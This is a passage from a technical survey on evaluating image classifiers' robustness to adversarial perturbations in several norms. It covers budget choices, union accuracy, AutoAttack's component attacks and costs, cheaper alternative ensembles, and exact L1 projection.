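The hardest norm (the one with the lowest accuracy) differs between datasets. Croce and Hein used E-AT to fine-tune L∞-trained ResNet-50 models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The resulting models had 46.0% accuracy under L∞ attack and 49.2% under L1 attack on CIFAR-10, but 27.3% under L∞ and 24.0% under L1 on ImageNet. L∞ was the hardest norm for all five L∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks that they fine-tuned in this comparison, and L1 was the hardest for all four on ImageNet. For the E-AT models trained from scratch on MNIST, the hardest norm was L2.

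This affects which model to start from. On CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein got the best union accuracy by starting from L∞-trained models. Among the ResNet-50 models on ImageNet, the best starting point was one trained against L2 changes, which already had some L1 robustness. It reached 23.1% union accuracy after one epoch.

The datasets differ in far more than their budgets, so these comparisons can't show that the budgets are responsible. Jiang and Singh provide better evidence, because they changed one budget at a time on CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch for each setting. These are some of their results for E-AT (accuracies in percent):

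| L∞ budget | L2 budget | L1 budget | L∞ accuracy | L2 accuracy | L1 accuracy | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.5 | 12 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 55.4 | 55.4 |
| 4/255 | 0.5 | 12 | 58.9 | 66.4 | 54.6 | 53.7 |
| 12/255 | 0.5 | 12 | 28.8 | 64.0 | 50.1 | 28.7 |
| 16/255 | 0.5 | 12 | 18.8 | 58.7 | 47.7 | 18.7 |
| 8/255 | 0.5 | 6 | 43.1 | 67.9 | 63.9 | 42.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.5 | 18 | 39.8 | 65.8 | 44.3 | 38.0 |
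| 8/255 | 0.25 | 12 | 41.3 | 75.6 | 52.9 | 40.5 |
| 8/255 | 1.0 | 12 | 41.0 | 47.3 | 52.8 | 40.3 |
| 8/255 | 1.5 | 12 | 41.0 | 25.5 | 52.9 | 25.5 |

With an L∞ budget of 4/255, the value used on ImageNet, L1 becomes the hardest norm on CIFAR-10 too. At 12/255 and above, L∞ accuracy determines union accuracy almost completely. Tripling the L1 budget from 6 to 18 lowers L1 accuracy by nearly 20 points but union accuracy by less than 5, because L∞ remains the hardest norm. The accuracies in the two norms are sometimes close, though. After Jiang and Singh fine-tuned an existing model with E-AT at an L1 budget of 15, its accuracy was 42.8% in L1 and 43.5% in L∞.

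The last three rows describe what is in effect the same model, because E-AT never trains on L2 attacks and the L2 budget affects only the test. Raising that budget from 0.25 to 1.0 lowers L2 accuracy by 28 points but union accuracy by only 0.2. Raising it further to 1.5 lowers union accuracy by another 15 points. L2 accuracy does not drop suddenly near the hull radius of 0.61. Even at a budget of 1.0, well beyond that radius, L2 is not the hardest norm for this model.

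The budgets also affect how training methods compare. With the L∞ budget at 2/255, the models that Jiang and Singh trained from scratch had union accuracies of 55.4% for E-AT, 56.4% for MAX and 59.1% for their own method, RAMP. With the L2 budget at 1.5 and the L∞ budget back at 8/255, the union accuracies were 25.5%, 35.6% and 37.1%. MAX's lead over E-AT grew from one percentage point to ten because MAX, unlike E-AT, trains on L2 attacks. The extra robustness came with lower clean accuracy, 74.6% for MAX compared with 83.5% for E-AT.

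The two norms RAMP trains on depend on the budgets. Jiang and Singh compare models that were each trained against a single norm, then choose the two norms in which these models have the lowest accuracy. They choose L1 and L2 when the L∞ budget is 2/255, and L2 and L∞ when the L2 budget is 1.5.

### Reasons for choosing a budget

The traditional reason for keeping budgets small is that the change should not alter what a person recognizes in the picture. Croce and Hein make this argument for L1, saying that sparse changes leave most of the image untouched and so should not affect the classifier's decision. The change can still be visible. An L1 budget of 12 allows four white pixels, which anyone would notice in a picture of a frog, but they would still recognize the frog.

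This argument only sets an upper limit on the budget, so 8 would satisfy it as well as 12 does. The conventional budgets also don't keep the average change per value constant across datasets. If the budget is spread evenly over the image, L1 allows a change of about 1/255 per value on CIFAR-10 and 0.4/255 on ImageNet, while L2 allows 2.3/255 and 1.3/255. In all three norms, the ImageNet budgets are roughly half as large per value as those on CIFAR-10. The MNIST budgets are several times larger than either, at 76/255 in L∞, 18/255 in L2 and 3.3/255 in L1. That may be reasonable for black and white digits, which stay legible under a lot of noise, but "robust in L2" therefore refers to quite different amounts of noise on different datasets.

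Another aim is to make the norms equally difficult, so that union accuracy reflects all of them. The usual CIFAR-10 budgets don't do this. In Croce and Hein's experiments, networks trained and tested in the same norm were about 20 points more accurate in L2 than in L∞. The L2 budget is so easy that L2 accuracy could fall a long way without much effect on the union. An L2 budget of 1.0 would bring the norms closer in difficulty. At that budget, Jiang and Singh's RAMP model had 46.0% accuracy in L∞, 46.5% in L2 and 48.1% in L1, with a union accuracy of 44.1%.

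Balanced budgets would make the union more informative about L2, but the balance depends on the models used to set it. E-AT at the same budgets is less balanced, with 41.0%, 47.3% and 52.8%. If researchers later found a much better L1 defence, they would have to raise the L1 budget to restore the balance, and the new figures would not be comparable with the old ones. A real attacker's options also need not be equally hard to resist.

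Convention is probably the strongest reason for using 8/255, 0.5 and 12 in a new CIFAR-10 paper, since most earlier results use them. A researcher who picks different budgets has to retest, and probably retrain, every baseline. But when everyone also trains at those budgets, a method can do well because it suits them, as E-AT does when the L2 budget lies inside the hull. Testing at the same budgets cannot show how quickly that advantage disappears at others. The ImageNet budgets therefore deserve some caution, because Croce and Hein chose an L2 budget that matches the geometry behind their own method. I would not call that unfair, since they state the reason openly, but testing at another L2 budget would be a useful check.

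### Accuracy over a range of budgets

Researchers who report accuracy at many budgets don't have to defend a single choice. For one norm, the results form a curve that starts at the clean accuracy when the budget is zero and falls as the budget grows. Attacks that search for the smallest successful change, including the minimum-norm ensembles discussed in the next section, can produce the whole curve without a separate run for each budget.

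The idea extends to several norms. For each image i that the model classifies correctly, let r₁(i), r₂(i) and r∞(i) be the sizes of the smallest successful changes found in L1, L2 and L∞. For images that the model already gets wrong, set all three to zero. Then

union accuracy at (ε1, ε2, ε∞) = share of images with r₁(i) > ε1, r₂(i) > ε2 and r∞(i) > ε∞

Suppose the smallest successful changes found for an image are 11 in L1, 0.9 in L2 and 10/255 in L∞. The image does not count as robust at the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, because 11 is below the L1 budget of 12. It would count if the L1 budget were 7.84. With these three numbers stored for each image, anyone can compute an upper bound on union accuracy for any set of budgets, including budgets chosen after the attacks ran.

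A full table of results for three budgets is hard to read. An evaluator can instead multiply the usual budgets by a common factor t and plot union accuracy against t, which gives a single curve. But this keeps the ratios between the budgets fixed, so the curve would not show the effect of raising only the L2 budget. The benchmark MultiRobustBench similarly tests each attack at twenty strengths.

Changing the budget can change both the gap between models and their ranking. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein tested the same models at L1 budgets of 8 and 12. At 8, Madaan and colleagues' model and Maini and colleagues' AVG model were nearly tied, at 60.6% and 60.3% accuracy. At 12, they had 51.9% and 46.8%. Two weaker models, both L∞ defences, changed places. One led the other by 30.1% to 22.4% at 8 but trailed by 15.1% to 16.9% at 12. The gap at 12 could be due to chance in a test on 1,000 images,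 but the first model had clearly lost its large lead.

Reporting curves doesn't entirely remove the need to choose budgets. Adversarial training needs a specific budget for each norm, and a model trained at 8/255 will usually look better near 8/255 than far from it. Anyone who ranks models by a single number also has to pick a point on the curve or decide how to weight the budgets. The usual budgets are still the obvious ones to report alongside the curve for comparison with published results.

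## Running AutoAttack in every norm

After choosing a budget for each norm, the evaluator needs strong attacks that require no manual tuning. The usual choice is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks designed to run with the same settings on every model. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* and tested it on 49 deterministic models from published defences, 43 trained for L∞ robustness and six for L2. For all but one model, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight.

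AutoAttack covers one norm per run, so evaluating three norms takes three runs. The 2020 version had no L1 mode. Croce and Hein added one a year later, with changes to two of the attacks. The next section explains these changes.

### APGD on the cross-entropy loss

The first attack is a version of PGD designed to increase the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the true label. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and Croce and Hein found that its loss soon levels off and that the best step size differs from model to model.

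Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with a large step of 2ε and reduces it as the run goes on. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, APGD halves the step size if either of these is true:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not improved since.

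After halving the step size, APGD returns to the point with the highest loss so far. It searches the whole ball during the long early phase, then refines the best point in later phases. Each update carries over a quarter of the previous movement, which smooths the path while the steps are large.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, which used three step sizes, each with and without momentum. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD lowered accuracy further than the best of the six on 32 of 43 L∞ models. Most of the exceptions were models with gradient masking, where PGD did best with a step so large that the attack became a partly random search.

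### APGD on the targeted DLR loss

An attack that uses the cross-entropy loss can fail even with a better step size. A network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities. When the probability of the true label is very close to 1, the gradient of the loss is close to zero, and the computer may round it to exactly zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow.

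Multiplying all the logits by a large constant causes this problem without changing any decisions. For example, a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 81.3%, and APGD on cross-entropy only reduces it to 79.7%. Croce and Hein found that PGD became far more effective once they divided the network's logits by a constant.

The second attack therefore runs APGD on a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, the targeted difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

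targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

Here z_y is the logit of the true label, z_t is the logit of the target (a chosen wrong label), and z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the highest, third highest and fourth highest logits. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number doesn't change the fraction, because the number cancels. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change it either, because the numerator and denominator are both differences.

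Suppose the logits are 5, 3, 2 and 1, where 5 belongs to the true label and 3 to the target. The loss is −2/3.5, or about −0.57. If the logits are 500, 300, 200 and 100, the loss is −200/350, which is the same value. Under cross-entropy, the second set of logits would give the wrong labels probabilities of around 10⁻⁸⁷ or less, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero.

The loss becomes positive when the target's logit exceeds the true label's, and the model then misclassifies the image. AutoAttack runs this attack once for each of the nine wrong labels with the highest logits on the clean image, which on CIFAR-10 covers every wrong label. On three CIFAR-10 models, targeting the labels one at a time gave accuracies about 12 points lower than five restarts of the untargeted version. The formula uses the fourth highest logit, so the classifier must have at least four classes.

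### FAB and Square Attack

FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) searches for the smallest change that fools the model. At each step, it treats the network as linear near the current point, which makes the boundary between the true label and a target label flat. It then moves to that flat boundary by the shortest route in the chosen norm, with a bias towards the original image. If the new point fools the model, FAB records it if it is the closest to the original so far, then moves part of the way back towards the original and tries again. The attack succeeds if the smallest change found is within the budget.

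FAB estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the difference between the two logits by the size of that difference's gradient. Rescaling the logits multiplies the difference and its gradient by the same factor, so the estimate does not change. The attack still requires useful gradients, though.

Square Attack uses no gradients. It starts from a random change, then repeatedly picks a random square of the image, tries a new change there, and keeps it if the loss, computed from the model's outputs, improves. The squares shrink over 5,000 queries. Random search is less efficient than following a good gradient, but gradient masking doesn't affect it.

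The following L∞ results from Croce and Hein's tests show where the attacks differ. Besides Atzmon's network, the table includes one by Wang and Zhang and one by Xiao, Zhong and Zheng. The last of these keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes its output jump as the input changes. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly:

| Model | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
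|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 92.8 | 59.1 | 33.6 | 31.2 | 64.2 | 29.4 |
| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.5 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 88.6 | 88.5 |

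On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, the three gradient-based attacks agree closely and Square Attack is the weakest. On Xiao's network, FAB fails on every image the network had classified correctly, while Square Attack is the strongest. On Wang and Zhang's model, the attacks succeed on partly different images, so the four together lower accuracy by almost two points more than the strongest one alone.

Targeted APGD was the most dependable single attack, never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any model. The largest gaps for the other attacks were 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD on cross-entropy.

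### The cost of three norms

A convenient unit of cost is the pass, which is one run of the network forwards to get its outputs or backwards to get a gradient. An APGD iteration takes one of each. The standard settings for an image that withstands every attack are:

| Attack | Runs in L∞ and L2 | Passes | Runs in L1 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 1 × 100 iterations | 200 | 5 × 100 iterations | 1,000 |
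| APGD, targeted DLR | 9 × 100 iterations | 1,800 | 5 × 100 iterations | 1,000 |
| FAB, targeted | 9 × 100 iterations | 2,700 | 9 × 100 iterations | 2,700 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 5,000 | 5,000 queries | 5,000 |
| Total | | 9,700 | | 9,700 |

The FAB figure comes from the pass counts in *Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis et al., 2025), which work out at about three passes per iteration. The L1 mode uses more restarts and fewer targeted runs, but the total is the same. An image that withstands every attack in all three norms therefore takes about 29,100 passes.

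The average is lower because AutoAttack drops an image as soon as one attack succeeds. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, counted the passes for a CIFAR-10 model that Maini and colleagues had trained against all three norms. AutoAttack used 3,587 passes per test image in L∞, 5,807 in L2 and 4,195 in L1, or 13,589 in total. The model's accuracies were 35.5%, 58.9% and 41.3%, respectively. The number of passes rises with accuracy because most passes go to images on which every attack fails. A model with no robustness needed only about 200 passes per image in each norm.

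An evaluator who needs only the union figure can start with L∞ and attack only the remaining 35.5% of images in the other norms. Even if all of those took the full 9,700 passes in both L1 and L2, the total would be about 10,500 passes per test image, 23% fewer than attacking every image in every norm. The reduction is modest because the images that survive L∞ are also the ones that require the most passes.

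AutoAttack's running time depends mostly on the network. On one graphics card, Melis and colleagues needed about nine minutes in L∞ and eleven in L2 to test a small ResNet-18 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. A vision transformer took about 100 minutes in each norm. The largest models take far longer. In *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025), Pan, Wu and colleagues give times of 115 and 177 hours on an older card for the two leading models on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

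### Running only the two APGD attacks

A common shortcut is to leave out FAB and Square Attack, which reduces the number of passes for a surviving image from 9,700 to 2,000 per norm. For Melis and colleagues' ResNet-18, this shortened the L∞ test from 548 seconds to 139.

For adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10, the shortcut gives almost the same accuracy as full AutoAttack. Melis and colleagues tested three such models in L∞ and L2, and adding FAB and Square Attack never lowered accuracy by more than 0.2 points. In L1, with a budget of 12, Croce and Hein's *Mind the Box* reports a difference of at most 0.3 points for 11 of its 12 models. Three of the 12, trained against several norms by Maini and colleagues and by Madaan and colleagues, showed no difference.

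The twelfth network was Xiao's. The two APGD attacks left it with 27.2% L1 accuracy, but the full ensemble reduced this to 16.9%. The network's output changes in jumps, so its gradients are a poor guide to the effect of a larger change, but Square Attack does not use gradients. Melis and colleagues found a similar drop in L∞ on a different type of test model, a sparse ResNet-18 that relies on masked gradients. Its accuracy was 24.4% after the two APGD attacks and 13.5% after all four.

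The shortcut is not always safe, even for adversarially trained models. On MNIST, Square Attack was the strongest attack, or tied for strongest, on all nine L∞ models that Croce and Hein tested in 2020. Mądry's adversarially trained network had 90.6% accuracy under each APGD attack and 88.5% under the full ensemble. Jang and colleagues' network had 93.6% accuracy under the stronger APGD attack and 88.0% under the full ensemble. The evidence for the shortcut comes mainly from CIFAR-10 and does not carry over to MNIST.

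The shortcut overstates union accuracy by at most the sum of its errors in the separate norms, because FAB or Square Attack must succeed on every image it wrongly counts as robust in at least one norm. If the error is 0.3 points or less in each of three norms, union accuracy is at most 0.9 points too high. But the errors for a new defence are unknown until someone runs the missing attacks.

To check with little compute, an evaluator can run Square Attack on a random sample of the images that survive both APGD attacks in all three norms. If it fails on all 100 images in a sample, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that it would succeed on fewer than 3% of the surviving images. On Xiao's network, the two missing attacks succeeded on 38% of the images left in L1, so even a small sample would have revealed the problem.

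### When the standard ensemble is not enough

RobustBench restricts its leaderboard to models that generally have non-zero gradients, make deterministic predictions, and run no optimisation at test time. Standard AutoAttack works well under roughly these conditions, and AutoAttack's code now includes automatic checks for models that may not meet them.

**Randomised models.** Some defences add random noise or choose a random transformation for each prediction, so the same image can get different labels. For these models, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every APGD step and made Square Attack average the loss over 20 runs of the network before accepting a change. They also dropped FAB, because its adversarial examples lie so close to the boundary that a little noise can undo them. One run of APGD on each loss and 1,000 iterations of Square Attack take about 28,000 passes for an image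 that withstands every attack, nearly three times the normal number.

In L∞, this version gave lower accuracies than the original papers reported in all nine of Croce and Hein's tests, and by more than 10 points in seven of them. The accuracy of a defence by Yang and colleagues dropped from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%. Cross-entropy worked better than DLR here. It keeps lowering the model's confidence in the true label, so the wrong label is more likely to persist when the noise changes.

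Randomness also complicates counting successful attacks. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoAttackFix* that AutoAttack decides whether an image is adversarial from a single evaluation. A chance misclassification can therefore make it stop early and keep a weak adversarial example, which the model may well classify correctly on the next evaluation.

Union accuracy can also underestimate a randomized model's robustness. Suppose a model misclassifies an image 2% of the time whatever the attacker does. If 50 attacks and restarts across three norms each get one try, the chance that the model is right every time is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. Counting the image as a failure after one error would then make the model look much less robust than it is. It's better to test each candidate adversarial image several times, keep the one with the highest error rate across all the norms, and measure accuracy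 on it with fresh runs.

Some defences run an optimisation loop on every image before they classify it, for example to remove a suspected perturbation. An attack that uses gradients from the final classifier alone ignores this loop. The attacker has to compute gradients through the whole loop, or through a shorter version when the full loop takes too much memory. Diffusion-based purification, the defence that Liu and colleagues study, adds noise to the image and then removes it in many small steps with a generative model, so it combines a long computation with randomness.

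Some classifiers include non-differentiable steps, such as rounding pixel values or compressing the image, which give gradients that are zero or undefined. An attacker can run the real operation forwards and use a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so even unmodified it provides some protection against overestimating robustness, but its standard budget may be too small. The standard run of 5,000 queries left Xiao's network with 20.4% L∞ accuracy on the full test set, while a run with 10,000 queries and ten restarts left 8.0% on 500 images.

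An attack adapted to a defence uses knowledge of how that defence works. Its loss has to match the way the complete system decides. If a defence first guesses which kind of perturbation it faces and then passes the image to a specialised network, the attack must account for both the guess and the final label. The attacker can use approximations during the search, but the resulting image has to fool the real system. The evaluator should also adapt the attack in every norm, since a fix that restores useful gradients for L∞ may be too weak for the sparse changes that L1 allows.

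A model can also overfit slightly to the attacks in the ensemble. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein trained a model with L1 APGD and measured its accuracy as 60.3% under AutoAttack and 59.7% under five other attacks combined. The gap is small, but it suggests that the test should include some attacks that were not used in training.

### Cheaper and stronger alternatives

Melis and colleagues also switched AutoAttack's random starting points and its gradient averaging on and off, and saw little effect on the three adversarially trained models. The result for averaging is weak evidence about randomised defences, which they did not test. Their pass counts also barely rose with averaging switched on, although averaging 20 gradients would have multiplied APGD's passes by 20. They conclude that FAB and Square Attack are not worth the extra computation on models without masked gradients, which is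 convincing for CIFAR-10. The study covers only L∞ and L2 and doesn't measure union accuracy.

The constraint-relaxation attack by Pan and colleagues replaces the ensemble with a single attack that temporarily exceeds the budget. It starts with an ordinary PGD run to find the most likely wrong labels, then targets a few of them in turn for up to 150 steps each. With a budget of 8/255, the limit is 12/255 for the first ten steps and 8/255 for the next 20, except for one step at 4/255. The following 30 steps repeat this pattern with half the deviation, so the limit starts at 10/255. After every step, the attack clips the change to the real budget and checks whether the result fools the model. Exceeding the budget during the search can lead to valid adversarial examples that a search kept within the budget would miss.

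Pan and colleagues compared their attack with AutoAttack on 105 models from RobustBench, covering CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Their attack found more adversarial examples on 95 of the models, with 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes on average, which makes it attractive for large models. But they tested it only in L∞ and reported no union figures, so it could replace at most one of the three runs in a union evaluation. It also relies on gradients throughout and has no counterpart to Square Attack.

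Scionis and colleagues cover more norms (L0, L1, L2 and L∞). They build ensembles of attacks that, like FAB, look for the smallest successful change and so give a curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size. In each norm, an ensemble can use 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. The method starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds passes to whichever attack most reduces, per extra pass, the gap between the ensemble's curve and the curve from running all the available attacks at full length. In L∞, the 4,000-pass ensemble uses 800 passes for an attack called FMN and 3,200 for a minimum-norm version of APGD.

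They selected the ensembles on 17 models and tested them on 13 others. At the single budget used in each norm for comparison, the largest ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 models in L2, on 10 in L1 and on 5 in L∞. On average, measured accuracy was 1.5 points lower than under AutoAttack in L2 and 0.6 points lower in L1, but 0.2 points higher in L∞. The L1 budget on ImageNet was 40, far below the 255 used in most multi-norm work, so those L1 accuracies are not comparable with the usual ones.

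Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10 and found that 17 of the 20 defences moved at least five places in the ranking. They rank models separately in each norm and report no union accuracy. But their method finds a smallest successful change for every image, which is what the formula in the previous section needs, provided the images are the same in every norm.

A fixed number of passes makes the amount of compute predictable, though not always lower. Three norms take 12,000 passes per image with the smallest ensembles and 36,000 with the largest, compared with 13,589 for AutoAttack on Maini and colleagues' model. Testing with the smallest ensembles can still rule out a weak candidate early. If the candidate's union accuracy is already below an established model's under the largest ensembles, it can be rejected, because further attacks can only lower its accuracy.

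All the attacks in these ensembles need gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that they don't faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients. Square Attack, which doesn't use them, is therefore still worth adding. AutoAttack can also be the stronger test in the norm where a model is least accurate. On Maini and colleagues' model, the largest ensemble lowered L1 accuracy from 41.3% to 40.3%, but L∞ accuracy was 36.0% under the ensemble and 35.5% under AutoAttack. L∞ is the hardest norm for this model, so AutoAttack gives the tighter upper limit on its union accuracy.

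## Attacking correctly in the L1 norm

AutoAttack's L1 mode has its own versions of APGD and Square Attack because the usual way of building an attack works badly in this norm. The steepest L1 step changes only one pixel value, and most of the L1 ball lies outside the set of valid images.

Near the current picture, changing value i by a small amount δᵢ raises the loss by about gᵢ × δᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient for that value. If the total size of the changes is fixed, the attacker does best by putting all of it into the value with the largest |gᵢ|. An attack that follows this rule changes one value per step, so it needs at least 25 steps to change 25 values, and a typical run has only 100.

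Pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 1, so no value can change by more than 1. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 12, the pure steepest step would move a single value by 12. The attacker can really use only those points of the L1 ball that are also valid pictures:

S = { x + δ : Σ|δᵢ| ≤ ε, and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i }

This set, S, is the intersection of the L1 ball and a box. The box causes less trouble in the other norms. The L∞ ball is itself a box, so clipping enforces both constraints exactly, and an L2 budget of 0.5 cannot move any value by more than half its range. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein derived the correct projection and the correct steepest step for S and built their L1 attacks on them.

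### SLIDE and the first L1 version of PGD

Tramèr and Boneh had already noticed that plain PGD is inefficient in L1. Their alternative, SLIDE (Sparse L1 Descent), changes many values at every step:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for every pixel value.
2. Select the values whose gradients are largest in size, by default the top 1%.
3. Move all the selected values by the same amount, each in the direction of its gradient's sign, so that the changes add up to a fixed step size.
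4. Project the result onto the L1 ball.

On CIFAR-10, the top 1% is 31 of the 3,072 values. SLIDE's step size, scaled to a budget of 12, is 3.06, so each step changes each selected value by about 0.1.

Maini and colleagues wrote a different L1 version of PGD, which also changes more than one value at a time. Both groups chose the number of values to make the attack efficient and did not derive it from the geometry of the problem.

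The best number of values for SLIDE to move at each step depends on the model. Croce and Hein tried five settings, from 0.1% of the values (three on CIFAR-10) to 10% (307), on 12 CIFAR-10 models. The default of 1% was the strongest for eight models, 3% for three and 0.1% for one. A bad choice can make the attack much weaker. One L∞-trained network had 14.2% accuracy under SLIDE at the default setting, but 59.4% at 10%. An evaluator who doesn't tune this setting could easily overestimate a model's robustness.

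### Projecting onto the ball and the box

Both of these attacks first project the proposed point onto the L1 ball, ignoring the pixel limits, and then clip every value to the range from 0 to 1. The result is always a valid picture within the budget, because clipping can only bring a value closer to its original. But it is often not the closest such picture to the proposed point, and it can leave much of the budget unused.

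Suppose an image has two values, x = (0.9, 0.5), and the budget is 0.5. A step to the point (1.6, 0.7) changes the values by 0.7 and 0.2. These changes add up to 0.9, so the point is outside the ball.

To project onto the L1 ball, the attack reduces the size of every change by the same amount λ, stopping at zero, with λ chosen so that the total equals the budget. Here λ is 0.2, which gives a change of (0.5, 0). The first value would then be 1.4, so clipping reduces its change to 0.1, and the final change is (0.1, 0). Projection removed the second value's change so that the first value could change by 0.5, but clipping then limited that change to 0.1.

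The exact projection takes the box into account from the start. The first value can rise by only 0.1, and the second keeps its full change of 0.2. The result, (0.1, 0.2), is well within the budget. The exact method uses 0.3 of the budget, while the two-stage method uses 0.1.

In general, let u be the proposed point and let rᵢ be the room that value i has in the direction of its change (1 − xᵢ if it rises, xᵢ if it falls). The exact projection changes value i by

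sign(uᵢ − xᵢ) × max(0, min(|uᵢ − xᵢ| − λ, rᵢ))

If the changes fit the budget with λ = 0, λ stays at 0. Otherwise, λ is the number that makes their sizes add up to exactly ε. For example, if the proposed point is (1.6, 1.0), the changes before projection are 0.7 and 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the formula gives a change of (0.1, 0.4), which uses the whole budget of 0.5. The two-stage method gives (0.1, 0.15), which uses only half the budget.

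As λ grows, the total change decreases piecewise linearly, with at most 2d breakpoints, where d is the number of pixel values. The algorithm finds λ by sorting these breakpoints and going through them until the total change reaches ε. Sorting takes most of the time, so the running time is O(d log d), the same as for the plain L1 ball.

Croce and Hein prove that the two-stage method never uses more of the budget than the exact projection, and that under fairly weak conditions it uses strictly less. In their simulations of attack steps from random points, when a step changed fewer than about 50 values, the exact projection stayed on the surface of the L1 ball, while the two-stage result was far inside it. SLIDE changes only 31 values per step, so it has difficulty reaching large parts of the threat model.

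When Croce and Hein put the exact projection into SLIDE and into Maini and colleagues' attack, both improved in most tests, but only slightly. Their own attack gained much more from it. The projection error therefore explains only part of the older attacks' weakness, and the choice of step matters too.

### The steepest step inside the box

The box also changes which step is steepest. The attacker wants the change δ that raises the loss most, as estimated from the gradient, while staying inside S:

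maximise Σ gᵢδᵢ subject to Σ|δᵢ| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1

Each unit of budget used on value i raises the estimate by |gᵢ|, until the value reaches 0 or 1. The best plan is therefore to rank the values from largest |gᵢ| to smallest and push each to its limit in turn until the budget runs out. The last value may move only part of the way.

Suppose x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.2), the gradient is (3, −2, 1) and the budget is 1. The first value rises by 0.1 and reaches 1. The second falls by 0.5 and reaches 0. That leaves 0.4 for the third, so the step is (0.1, −0.5, 0.4), and it raises the estimated loss by 0.3 + 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.7. The pure L1 step would put the whole budget on the first value, and after clipping it would raise the estimate by only 0.3.

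Croce and Hein calculate how many values the steepest step is expected to change in a random picture whose values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The room each value has to move is then also uniform between 0 and 1, with a mean of one half, so changing about 2ε values should use up the budget of ε.

A lower bound takes a little more work. The step changes more than m values exactly when the room in the first m adds up to less than ε. The expected number is therefore the sum of these probabilities over m = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

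E[number changed] = Σ P(r₁ + … + r_m < ε)

At ε = 12, the first 13 probabilities (m from 0 to 12) are all 1, because no value has more than 1 unit of room. For m from 13 to 24, the total room has a median of m/2, which is at most 12, so each of these 12 probabilities is at least one half. The sum is therefore at least 13 + 6 = 19. Croce and Hein simplify the bound to (⌊3ε⌋ + 1)/2, which is 18.5. The actual expected number is about 24.67.

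Photographs are not uniform noise, so the number of values the steepest step changes varies from picture to picture. On a purely black and white digit, each value can move by either one unit or not at all, so with a budget of 10 the steepest step changes exactly ten values. The result still justifies changing many values in each step, as the older attacks do. It also explains why no fixed number suits every picture, because the right number depends on the gradient and on how close the influential values already are to 0 or 1.

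### How L1-APGD works

An attack that changed only 2ε values per step would still make slow progress in 100 iterations. L1-APGD, the L1 version of Auto-PGD, therefore starts by changing many values per step and changes fewer as the run goes on.

As in SLIDE, each step selects the k values with the largest gradients and moves them all by the same amount. The attack then applies the exact projection. At the start, k is 20% of all values, or 614 on CIFAR-10, and the step size η equals the budget. With a budget of 12, the first step moves each of the 614 values by about 0.02, or 5/255.

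The attack updates k and η at regular checkpoints, which come every four iterations in a run of 100. It uses the point with the highest loss so far:

- The new k is the number of values that differ between this best point and the original picture, divided by 1.5.
- If the new k is at least 95% of the old one, the attack divides η by 1.5, but never lets it fall below a tenth of the budget.
- If k has dropped by more than 5%, the attack resets η to the full budget and continues from the best point.

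Suppose the best point at the first checkpoint differs from the original in 600 values. The new k is 400, far below the old k of 614, so the step size stays at 12. Much later, the best point might differ in 60 values at two checkpoints in a row. Then k stays at 40 and the step size falls to 8. If the count still doesn't change, the step size keeps falling to 5.3, 3.6, 2.4 and 1.6, and stops at 1.2.

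The step-size rule keeps steps large while the number of changed values is still falling, which helps the attack explore. Once that number is stable, the attack has probably found roughly the right set of values to change, and smaller steps can refine it. The number can fall because the projection subtracts λ from every change, which removes the smallest changes altogether. Croce and Hein found that towards the end of a run the steps changed about 2ε values on average, although no rule in the algorithm sets that target.

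L1-APGD does not necessarily produce the sparsest change. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares it with an attack called AFW, run with p = 1.01 instead of p = 1. On most models, L1-APGD changed more values than AFW. The comparison covers only sparsity, so it is not evidence that AFW fools models more often.

#### Starting with a larger budget

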